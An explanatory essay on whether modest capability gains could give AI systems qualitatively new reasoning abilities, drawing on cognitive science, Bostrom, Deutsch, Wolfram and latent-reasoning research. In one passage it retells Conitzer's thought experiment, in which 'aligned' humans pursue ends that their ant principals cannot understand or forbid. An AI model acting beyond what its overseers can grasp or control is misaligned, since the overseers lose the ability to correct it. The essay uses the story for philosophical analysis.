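# Whether Modest Capability Gains Could Unlock Qualitatively New Reasoning Abilities in AI Systems

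## What would count as a new kind of reasoning

Four million years ago, the ancestors of modern humans had brains about as large as an ape's. Human brains have since tripled in size, for reasons that remain uncertain, according to *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024). Unlike chimpanzees, humans speak, keep accounts and prove theorems, and have walked on the Moon. This history has led writers on artificial intelligence (AI) to ask whether other abilities as consequential as language exist, and whether an AI system could gain one through an improvement that looked minor at the time.

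A capability gain makes a system better at things it can already do to some degree, as when a chess program wins more of its games. A qualitatively new ability lets a system solve a class of problems that it could not realistically solve before, however much time or practice it had.

### Three claims that usually travel together

People who expect such a jump tend to make three claims at once: that qualitatively new abilities beyond language exist, that a modest capability gain could reach one, and that nobody could predict its arrival. One example is *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of human extinction from AI. It infers from the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains that a small change had a large effect, then warns that nobody knows where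 the thresholds for AI lie.

The central idea is a threshold effect, in which a small change in a smoothly rising quantity causes a large change in outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces, on average, slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. If adding a little uranium raises that average just above one, the reaction grows exponentially.

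Fission also shows why the claims need separate treatment. A small addition of uranium can start a self-sustaining chain reaction, but physicists can calculate the required amount beforehand, so a large effect from a small cause can be predictable. New abilities might exist but be open only to machines built very differently from today's, in which case small gains would never reach them. An unforeseen ability might also come from a decade of enormous effort rather than a modest gain. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some of this, suggesting that a model three or four times larger might suffice, or that an entirely new design might. Even if apes' descendants crossed one threshold, as in their human example, it does not follow that there is another above it.

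### A working test

Many improvements feel like new powers to whoever has just acquired them, so "qualitatively new" needs a test that an improvement can fail. A workable test is whether a system can now solve a class of problems that it could not solve in practice before, even with more time or more attempts.

*The Power of Representation*, a chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman on how notations and other aids help people think, describes a game in which two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. Suppose one player holds 8, 4 and 5 and the other holds 2 and 3. Most people have to calculate to find the second player's best move. But if they arrange the nine digits in a square so that every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses, and they can see at a glance that the second player should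 take 6 to block the diagonal 4-5-6. The square makes the game easier, which is a capability gain. The change fails the test for a new kind of reasoning, however dramatic it feels, because only eight triples of digits sum to 15 and a patient player can go through them all.

The words "in practice" are important to the test. If the standard were "in principle", hardly anything would count as new, since a person with endless time and paper could follow the steps of any computation. Norman remarks that an unaided mind could in principle find the higher-order patterns that people find with pencil and paper, but that in practice the limits on what anyone can keep in mind at once mostly prevent it. Psychologists call this limited capacity to hold and manipulate items "working memory". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "quality superintelligence" relies on the same qualification. *Superintelligence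 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, explains it as a mind that can do intellectual tasks humans cannot do in practice.

The number of extra attempts also needs a limit. A person can open a four-digit combination lock in a weekend by trying all ten thousand settings, but nobody will open a forty-digit lock that way. The point at which a task becomes impossible rather than slow depends on the budget, which might be a working lifetime for a person or all the computing power a company can buy for an AI system. The test therefore gives clear results in extreme cases and arguable ones in between.

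### Language and four inventions

Language counts as a new kind of reasoning because it lets people do things that more practice with an old ability would not. For example, *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) points out that human adults use language to handle exact numbers in ways that other animals do not reach even after a great deal of training.

Language also seems to be, at least in part, a change in the mind itself. Some deaf people in Nicaragua grow up without access to any spoken or signed language and develop their own gesture systems, known as homesign, which they continue to use as adults. That they do this without a teacher suggests language is more than a tool. But *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that, without linguistic input, watching other people did not lead homesigners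 to understand that someone else can believe something false. Some of what language does for thought apparently has to come from a community that already has a language.

Experiments on counting have come closest to separating what the mind can do alone from what it can do with a tool. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no word for any exact quantity. When Frank and colleagues asked speakers to describe sets of spools of thread, they used the word that an earlier researcher had translated as "one" for as many as six spools. The researchers also gave fourteen adults matching tasks, in which an experimenter set out some spools and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons. With the spools and balloons in parallel lines, participants got 54 of 56 trials right. They got only 24 of 56 right when the experimenter hid the spools behind a folder, and the same number when the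 line of spools ran away from them, at a right angle to the balloons.

The Pirahã could tell seven from eight but had no way to carry an exact number from one place or moment to another. An earlier study by Peter Gordon had found errors even with parallel lines, which suggested that people without number words lack the concept of an exact quantity. Frank and colleagues suspect those errors arose because the batteries Gordon used rolled about on an uneven surface. In Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson's companion experiment, *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Americans performed much like the Pirahã when verbal interference kept them from counting, so people can lose the ability for a few minutes without any change to the brain.

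Later work with the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others, fits this. According to MIT, people who could count to ten began to make mistakes at eight or nine objects, and those who could count to fifteen at thirteen or fourteen. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the researchers concluded that a list of number words makes large exact numbers possible, not merely easier. This is still disputed. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) mentions research with Indigenous Australian children suggesting that general mental abilities play a larger role. In the paper's experiment, twelve speakers of Awetý matched quantities up to twenty about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. But both groups had words for every quantity tested, so the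 result cannot show how people handle quantities they have no words for. The aid also need not be a word. Fingers or pebbles would have worked just as well for the Pirahã if they had been in the habit of using them to keep track of quantities.

Writing does for records and long arguments what number words do for quantities. Norman claims that societies without writing have no advanced mathematics or science because they cannot have them. This interpretation of history is untested, and such societies also lack formal schools and much else that might matter. Some of what writing does fails the test for a new kind of reasoning, since people can memorise very large amounts, such as a long poem, if they spend years on it. But officials almost certainly need writing to search, cross-check and correct a land register with a hundred thousand entries.

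Place-value notation, in which the 3 in 306 means three hundred because of its position, is the surprise on the list, given its reputation as one of the great liberations of thought. Norman himself describes multiplying 306 by 238 in Roman numerals as possible, though very difficult, and he considers addition easier in the Roman system. To add CCCVI and CCXXXVIII, a pupil combines the letters, sorts them into CCCCCXXXVVIIII, and trades five Cs for a D and two Vs for an X. The answer is DXXXXIIII, or 544, and the pupil never has to learn a table of sums. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) concludes from step-by-step models that the two systems are computationally close for multiplication as well, which many scholars dispute. If that conclusion is right, place value was a large and valuable capability gain for everyday sums, but a patient Roman clerk could have got the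 same answers.

Formal proof is the clearest example here of a new kind of reasoning, because it can settle questions that no amount of searching can. One such question is whether the prime numbers (those divisible only by themselves and 1) ever run out. Searching for larger primes can't show that they never do, because any prime found might be the last. Euclid proved it in a few lines. Multiplying together all the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

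The controlled experiment passes for a similar reason. If a ball rolls further from a steep, smooth ramp than from a shallow, rough one, we can't tell whether slope or surface made the difference, however often we repeat the comparison. Changing one thing at a time solves this problem, and the method is clearly a tool. In *All Other Things Being Equal*, Chen and Klahr (1999) studied how 87 children between seven and ten learn the method, and devised a short lesson to teach it. Lorch, Lorch and Wheeler write in *Oversimplifying Teaching of the Control of Variables Strategy* that brief direct teaching gives many fourth-graders a rudimentary grasp of it. However, according to *Using process features to investigate scientific problem-solving in large-scale assessments*, it does not reliably develop without practice or instruction, and some adults still struggle with it.

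Of the five, then, only language is plausibly a change in the mind, and even then only partly. People learned to do the other four without such a change. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so the first people to write had much the same brains as the thousands of generations before them who did not. The brain still mattered, because a tool is useful only to a mind that can learn to use it. Nobody has managed to teach a chimpanzee to prove anything.

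### How a language model is made, and what "modest" could mean

The current debate centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment at each point in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuations a little more probable. The network picks up whatever helps it predict, including grammar and arithmetic, which nobody programs in.

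Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces answers to a problem, a scoring system rates them (for a mathematics problem, it may compare the result with the known solution), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers increasingly look to the stages after pretraining for improvements, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of a review of the field, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026).

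A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. This makes it useful to write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then only has to add the two. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought.

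"A modest gain" can mean several things. The most literal is somewhat more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which usually grows because the network is larger or reads more text. A human brain is about three times the size of an ape's, and a threefold increase is very small by the AI industry's standards. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which would mean about a thousandfold growth in four years. Parameters are not brain tissue, so the comparison shows only that a threefold increase would be unremarkable in the industry. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

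"Modest" can also describe a gain in performance. For example, a model's error rate may fall from one in a hundred steps to one in two hundred. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a one-step question, but on a task several hundred steps long it may determine whether the model ever gets the right result. A gain whose measured effect is modest can still be expensive to achieve.

Another candidate is a single added component. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory, or the inability to keep learning after training, may be holding present systems back, and that something may "click" once developers fix the problem. The addition might be a small piece of software and still take years to find. The network design behind today's chatbots dates from 2017, and by their account it took until 2022 to mature.

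The last possibility is to improve the model's harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and attempts, without changing the model itself. A harness can keep notes for the model, run the programs it writes and have it try again when they fail. This is much like giving a person a notebook. If it makes a new class of problems solvable, the new ability belongs to the model and harness together.

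Chain of thought is hard to classify as either an external aid or an ability of the model itself. The written steps are outside the network, much like sums on paper. But reinforcement learning trains a model to write better steps by changing its parameters, the same ones that store what it learned in pretraining.

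## Arguments over whether any ability beyond language exists

No one can describe from experience an ability that no human has, so people who argue about whether such abilities exist have to reason indirectly, mostly from animal minds and the theory of computation. They also tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether anything is permanently beyond human understanding, whatever help people get. The second is whether a mind could have an ability that lets it solve problems humans cannot solve in practice. A person can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

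### Missing faculties

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence gets its strength from many smaller minds working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence does work that humans can't do in practice, but it need not be faster or better at what they already do.

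Bostrom argues that minds could have abilities that humans lack, based partly on people who lack one specific faculty. Some people with otherwise ordinary minds have congenital amusia, which leaves them unable to recognise or hum a simple tune. Others reason well but struggle to read social situations. If general intelligence were enough to recognise tunes, a clever person with amusia could do it by thinking harder. Bostrom concludes that such skills depend on specialised circuits in the brain. If so, humans might lack the circuits for other talents, and nobody would notice because nobody has those talents.

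The argument is weakest where it moves from known deficits to unknown talents. Doctors know that people with amusia are missing something because everyone around them can hear tunes, but if the whole species lacks a talent, there is no one to compare against. Someone with amusia can also work around part of the deficit by reading a score or using an electronic tuner to check whether two notes match. To count as a new kind of reasoning, a faculty would have to make it possible to solve problems that people could not solve with workarounds like these.

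### Minds closed to a truth

Philosophers named the permanent version of this gap long before the current debate about AI. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot, such as what an electron is. McGinn sees no reason for the series to stop at humans, whose brains are biological organs with limits like any other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had already argued for much the same idea, which he called "epistemic boundedness". The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In his favourite example, a rat in a maze can learn to turn right at every second fork, but no amount of training will teach it to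 turn right only at prime-numbered forks.

McGinn's candidate for a human blind spot is the link between the brain and consciousness. He thinks a natural property connects the two, but that people can't discover it through introspection, which reveals only experiences, or by studying the brain, which reveals only tissue and signals.

Long failure to solve a problem is poor evidence for closure, though, because a hard but solvable problem looks the same to the people stuck on it. For most of history, nobody could explain how living things pass their form on to their offspring, but biologists have since explained much of it. Even real closure would not show that an ability beyond language exists. If no possible mind could explain consciousness, humans would be closed to the explanation, but no other mind would have an ability that humans lack.

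In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tries to show what it would be like to live beneath a mind that can think of options humans can't. No human can give an example of such an option, so he uses the gap between humans and ants instead. He writes seven short memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow "aligned", meaning that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants conceive of it.

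In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never study anything else, so they are helpless when the ants start dying of a disease. In the second, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on farms, then release them beside the colonies so the humans can kill them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because nobody can explain to an ant what an anteater farm is. In the fourth, the humans may only give advice. They can tell the ants where the food and the predators are, but not what an infection is. By the seventh, a human council has decided that some ants would probably want to travel at close to the speed of light if they could understand the offer, and spaceship engineers are working on it.

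The memoirs vividly show what closure would deprive people of, but they don't show that anything could surpass humans as far as humans surpass ants. Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument that something could. He considers the possibility that there is "not much further to go" above human intelligence, but finds it implausible that so recent a species has already nearly reached a peak. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let people extend their understanding indefinitely, but he does not see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond what human brains can learn. He cites quantum physics, which people still do not understand intuitively after a century, as evidence that something might.

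Quantum theory is a curious example, because the astronomer Martin Rees has used it to make the opposite comparison, as something humans can understand and chimpanzees cannot. Physicists use it to calculate very accurately and to build working devices, but whether they understand it depends on whether understanding requires an intuitive picture.

### More than one kind of general mind

Comparisons with rats and ants place minds on a single scale. In *Are there cognitive realms?*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), explores the different possibility that two minds could both be fully general and still think in fundamentally different ways. A cognitive realm is a way of thinking that has no limit on what it could come to understand and that differs from other ways in the whole system by which its thoughts combine. The essay is openly speculative and has no clear example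 to work from.

The main reason to expect realms is that the parts of a mind adapt to one another. The essay compares this with Hebrew, in which most word roots have three letters. The grammar has patterns that suit three-letter roots, so speakers coin new roots with three letters, which entrenches the patterns. A mind could lock itself into a style of thinking in the same way, and might then be unable to borrow from another style piece by piece. Similarly, players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* build decks from cards that strengthen each other, so combining half of one excellent deck with half of another usually makes a bad one.

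On the other side, every mind faces the same laws of probability and the same limits on computation, which should push minds towards similar solutions. The best way to represent a given structure may also be the same for any mind that understands it well. And a mind that can imitate others closely enough to match their results can achieve the same things, even if it thinks differently inside. But copying foreign methods step by step may take a thousand times as long, so these arguments are strongest when time is plentiful.

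An ability beyond language could be a single new "micro-realm" rather than a whole realm. This is tsvibt's term for a bounded region such as mathematics, which has its own subject matter and mental operations but does not cover everything.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, made the question more precise in her review of tsvibt's essay. She treats a mind as a learning algorithm. Its "syntax", in her terminology, is the set of hypotheses it can consider and the probability it assigns to each before seeing any evidence. She asks whether some efficiently learnable syntax is universal, meaning that every other efficiently learnable syntax translates efficiently into it. If so, a mind with that syntax could, with manageable resources, learn whatever other minds learn. If not, some minds will easily learn things that others could learn only with prohibitive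 resources, or not at all. Kosoy describes the question as wide open.

She also thinks it plausible that people could never devise an algorithm with a richer syntax than their own, since devising it suggests that it already fits inside human thought. This inference seems hasty, because programmers can rarely do in their heads what their programs do, and even if an algorithm can be translated into human thought, the translation may be inefficient.

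### Steps that happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that the ladder is misleading. Modern humans have symbolic language and technology that improves on what earlier generations made, and chimpanzees have neither. He calls each of these differences a step from zero to one, and says that such a step can't be repeated. For example, a species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and everything after that improves on physics it already has. He also doubts that any future refinement of biology could matter as much as going from no understanding of evolution to the theory of natural selection.

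He draws on two earlier writers. The economist Robin Hanson had disputed the claim that people will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson wrote that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas humans already have sciences of mind that apply to a wide range of possible minds. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that people can already calculate how much computing even a computer built around an entire star could do, and how long its messages to a similar computer around another star would take.

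Each ability can go from zero to one only once, but that doesn't limit how many abilities there are. Writing and formal proof were both steps from none to some, and both came long after language. Vinding could treat them as parts of a single leap, since he describes it as a cultural process that took thousands of years and has sped up in recent centuries, but then it is hard to see why the leap should be over now. Naam's example also doesn't show what it needs to, because a spectator can know how many positions a chess computer examines each second without knowing why it gave up a bishop.

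Vinding also uses chess to argue that there may be less room above human ability than people imagine. A beginner has a rating of around 300 on the standard scale, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put a perfect player at about 3600. The gap between a beginner and the best human would then be more than three times the gap between the best human and perfection. But a rating measures how often one player beats another, so it would be the same whether the winner had a new way of thinking or simply made fewer mistakes. Vinding also acknowledges that chess is a limited game. Its rules and pieces are fixed, whereas a new concept in science can change which problems people are able to pose.

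James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues from biology that language was the last step. He starts from John Maynard Smith's 1995 book on the major transitions in evolution, the rare events that changed how living things store information and pass it on. Miles counts eight in four billion years, including the arrival of sexual reproduction, and language was the eighth. He argues that nothing could follow it because shared ideas allowed humans to live in groups far larger than any primate troop, and culture took over from biology in holding those groups together. After that, he says, natural selection had nothing to act on and could not make people any cleverer. He holds that the same would happen to any intelligent species on any planet.

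Even if this is right, it limits only minds that evolve, and engineers don't have to wait for natural selection to favour a more capable machine. The premise is also doubtful, because selection has continued to act on humans, sometimes driven by culture. For instance, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began keeping dairy animals. Language is the last transition only in the sense of being the most recent, and if eight have already happened, that is perhaps a mild reason to expect a ninth.

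### The universality argument

David Deutsch, a physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, has an argument that would apply to machines and aliens as well as to evolved animals. It answers Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch made the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. He has also defended it in conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, and with the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*. It goes roughly like this:

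1. Explanations consist of knowledge, which is a form of information. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which is computation of the kind that Alan Turing described.
2. Some computers are universal. Given the right program and enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The human brain is one of them.
3. Two universal computers can therefore differ only in their speed, their memory and their programs.
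4. People can make up for a lack of speed or memory with pencil and paper, with computers, and perhaps one day with brain implants.
5. People can make up for a difference in programs by learning. If they still could not understand something, it would have to be inexplicable, and Deutsch regards belief in an inexplicable world as equivalent to belief in the supernatural.
6. People can therefore understand anything that any other being can understand.

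Deutsch accepts some surprising consequences of his view. When Harris suggested that an alien might fail to teach humans just as a human would fail to teach a chicken quantum computation, Deutsch replied that a chicken lacks the memory and the necessary knowledge. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain is large enough to hold the knowledge of how to learn language, if surgeons could somehow put it there. He also told Patel that if someone were born without the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight, a device that computed the signals the missing part would have sent could give the person that faculty. This amounts to an answer to Bostrom's point about missing faculties.

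Few computer scientists would dispute the idea of a universal computer in step 2, but step 5 is much more doubtful. Rats cannot understand electrons, yet electrons are not supernatural, and McGinn believes that whatever humans cannot understand is just as natural. Deutsch can reply that humans are universal and rats are not. But step 2 is about which computations a brain can carry out, while step 5 needs a stronger kind of universality, the ability to understand every explanation. One kind of universality does not guarantee another. For example, ordinary numerals can express every whole number but cannot express one third without a notation for fractions.

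*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces a passage from Deutsch's book in which he says that further levels of universality are conceivable. He assumes only "tentatively" that the abilities that make something a person cannot come separately. His reason is that they all seem to have arrived together in humans.

### One word in 31,700 years

Step 4 raises the problem of cost. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses, so a large model that uses 500 billion parameters does about 10<sup>12</sup> operations, or a million million. Someone with a list of the parameters and enough paper could do the same sums by hand. At one operation per second, without stopping to sleep, the time needed for a single token would be

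10<sup>12</sup> seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 31,700 years.

The universality argument is correct that a person could in principle carry out every computation the model does. In practice, they would die before finishing the first word, since a reply of 500 tokens would take them nearly 16 million years.

Harris pressed Deutsch on a similar point by asking him to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that nobody born afterwards had exceeded it. Harris thought such a world would have neither the internet nor the concept of computation. Deutsch rejected the assumption that IQ works like this. When Harris instead asked him to picture seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing, Deutsch answered that something like this had been true for almost all of human existence. He thought people had always had the capacity to do science,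 but their culture had stopped them from using it.

If Deutsch is right, human brains were universal for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone did science, so universality guarantees very little about what people can do in practice. The methods that ended this period let people solve problems that earlier people could not have solved, which is what makes them a new kind of reasoning. Nothing in steps 1 to 6 rules out another such change. If the argument works, it shows that nothing is permanently beyond humans, but it leaves open whether a machine could have an ability that humans will lack for the next ten thousand years.

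### Whether a computer's answer is enough

Defenders of universality can reply that nobody would spend 31,700 years doing the arithmetic by hand. People build a computer that does it in a fraction of a second, and then they can understand the result. Deutsch quotes Einstein in this spirit: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

The reply works well in some cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their computer checked well over a thousand cases, far more than most mathematicians would want to check by hand. But the idea behind the proof is short enough that a mathematician can understand why those cases settle the question and leave the checking to the computer.

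In other cases people can use or check an answer without understanding it. A driver can follow satellite navigation across an unfamiliar city without learning how it chose the route. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but that does not teach them how to factor a number with hundreds of digits. The person with the pencil would have one fragment of text after 31,700 years of sums, but would not know why the sums produced that fragment.

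Several people made this objection in the comments on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. One wrote that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of elementary logic, and so could have performed any computational operation, but he would not have known why he was doing it or been able to work out any part he forgot. Another said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could calculate an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without being able to explain to himself what the result meant.

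A defender of Deutsch replied in the same discussion that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding, and the passages from the book support this. But the distinction weakens Deutsch's case. If being able to compute everything doesn't mean being able to understand everything, the fact that brains are universal computers is not enough to show that people can understand whatever another mind can.

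The claim that no ability beyond language exists would hold if every explanation could be split into pieces small enough for a human mind, so that someone could master one piece, trust it and move on to the next. People already read long proofs this way. But nobody has shown that all explanations can be split like this, and some might require holding thousands of interacting parts in mind at once.

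Deutsch could appeal to implants that enlarge human memory. Conitzer deliberately considers only humans whose brains stay roughly as they are today, so the two partly disagree about who counts as human. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* accepted that a gradually enlarged version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubted that this version could explain it to him as he is now.

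Bostrom's view is compatible with both positions. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his distinction between a mind's "direct reach", the tasks it can do itself, and its "indirect reach", the tasks it can do by first creating another kind of mind. All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. By the same reasoning, if humans built a quality superintelligence, its achievements would be within their indirect reach, even though they could not do the work themselves.

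### What each side would have to show

Someone who believes in an ability beyond language would have to name a class of problems that a mind with the ability solves with reasonable resources, and show that capable people cannot solve them even with ordinary computers, good teachers and years of effort. One brilliant discovery would not be enough, because people often learn to do what they first saw someone else do. To establish permanent closure, they would also have to show that no explanation could ever succeed. Evidence for that is hard to imagine, since the next explanation might always work.

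Those who deny that such abilities exist would need to show that people can work out or learn, in a feasible amount of time, whatever another mind can work out. This is close to the question that Kosoy calls wide open. Vinding would also need a reason to think that there are no abilities left to gain beyond those humans already have. Deutsch's claim about what is possible in principle is harder to refute with evidence. When Patel asked what could falsify Deutsch's related theory that all interesting problems are soluble, he answered that it was a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. He defends it by arguing that each claim of insolubility is a bad explanation. But a theory that no experiment can refute doesn't help predict what a particular machine will be able to do, which requires examining particular abilities.

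## Abilities humans lack that a machine might have

Six candidate abilities are specific enough for us to test whether each would let a machine solve a class of problems that people cannot solve in practice. Each starts from a limit that people know they have, or from something a machine does differently.

### Relating more than four things at once

Some researchers trace the difference between humans and other apes to a larger capacity for information, so a further increase is a natural place to look for abilities that humans lack. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that the central store of working memory holds only three to five meaningful items in young adults, though a familiar phone number may count as one item.

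Remembering four things is easier than working out how they depend on one another. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain measured how well people work out such dependencies. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented results on an everyday topic, and participants chose the wording that described it correctly. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference changes with a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. To keep the amount of material equal, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair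 of two-way problems, using eight bars in each case.

Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that four variables is about the limit. An account from the University of Queensland (2005) reports that confidence also fell, and that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision. Thirty academics reading bar charts are a narrow sample from which to infer a general limit on human reasoning. But they had the right training, and the wording made the task easier by treating a preference as a single thing, so most people would probably do worse.

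People can get around this limit with pencil and paper. If each variable has two values, a five-way interaction involves 32 bars. A patient student can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. Someone who saw the answer at a glance would only be quicker. An ordinary computer can even search for unknown interactions by going through the roughly 75 million ways of choosing five variables from a hundred. A larger working memory would pass the test only on problems that nobody knows how to break into steps like these.

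Predicting how proteins fold may be one such ability. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, and the position of each depends on many of the others. Biologists spent about fifty years using computers to try to predict the folded shape from the sequence, with limited success. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million shapes, far too many to measure in laboratories, where a single shape might take months or years. The network plausibly succeeds because it relates so many parts at once, though this is unproven. It does very little else, so it is more like one of the specialised circuits in Bostrom's argument than a better general mind.

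Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), offers the quadcopter as a simpler case. He writes that people learned to control helicopters, but never quadcopters until digital flight controllers made most of the adjustments. This is slightly overstated, because a few piloted four-rotor aircraft flew in the 1920s and 1950s. The example also illustrates speed better than complexity, since the controller is a cheap chip that corrects only four rotors, hundreds of times a second.

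### A million words

Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, is more interested in how many concepts a brain can hold. He begins with processes whose outcome can be found only by running every step. He calls this "computational irreducibility" and thinks the world is full of it. But he argues that any such process also contains regularities, or "pockets of reducibility", which let an observer skip steps. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse decades in advance without tracking the Moon through every minute in between.

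On this view, brains survive by exploiting such regularities, and each concept packages one. The concept "rock" lets a person ignore almost everything about an object and still know that kicking it will hurt. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram asks whether a bigger brain could handle millions. He says today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", which are clusters in their internal activity that mostly don't correspond to any human word. He concedes that many may be accidents of compression, with no use outside one place in one network.

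Wolfram expects mostly modest effects from a bigger vocabulary. Single words would replace nested phrases, making conversation faster, but the words would take longer to learn and shades of meaning would be harder to adjust. Technical jargon already has these effects. The figure of 30,000 words also understates what people can think about, because they can combine words to describe things they have no single word for, such as the grey light before snow. Wolfram finds that most higher abstractions do not feel structurally different once he understands them, but he suspects that some are out of reach for any brain-like system, however large. His example is combinators, a notation that builds all of computation from a few basic operations and that most people find almost impenetrable.

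He is bolder about "grand analogies", which carry an idea from one field to a distant one, say from relativity to biological evolution. Finding one requires knowledge of both fields, and nobody can now learn even the basics of every field. He thinks bigger brains or AIs could do something here that is fundamentally "beyond us". Language models are trained on text from more fields than any scholar has read, so they have material for finding such analogies. But two specialists can share what they know, and once somebody has found an analogy, people in both fields can usually follow it. Having more concepts therefore seems to be a difference of degree, unless some regularities need concepts that would take a lifetime to explain in existing words.

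### Reasoning without words

People can reason without words to some extent. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites brain-imaging studies in which the regions that handle language stay largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. But people seem unable to pursue many lines of deliberate thought at once. Wolfram describes a brain as producing a single stream of decisions, and thinks that a mind whose thoughts branched and merged would need a different design rather than more neurons. Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, seemed to give language models a limited ability to pursue several lines of reasoning at once.

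At each step of a chain of thought, a language model's last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The model converts this list into a probability for every possible token and picks one token. That token becomes the next input, which doesn't directly include any information about a close runner-up. Coconut skips the conversion. After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode, where it uses each hidden state as the next input. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", a second marker switches it back to writing text.

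Nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so Hao and colleagues could not train the model on examples. They started with problems that had full written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage they scored the model only on the remaining text, so training favored hidden states that helped predict it. When they skipped the stages and trained on the final format directly, Coconut did no better than a model that answered without any reasoning.

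The researchers used GPT-2, a small model by current standards, and a logic test they devised called ProsQA. A typical puzzle states that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, and asks whether Rex, who is a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. The model has to find the chain of statements that leads to the answer among several that do not. Coconut got 97.0% right, against 77.5% for a model that wrote its steps in words. When the researchers made Coconut switch to words partway through, its probabilities were spread over several possible next steps. In one puzzle it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one branch, then moved to a different branch one step later. The researchers interpreted this as a search along several paths at once.

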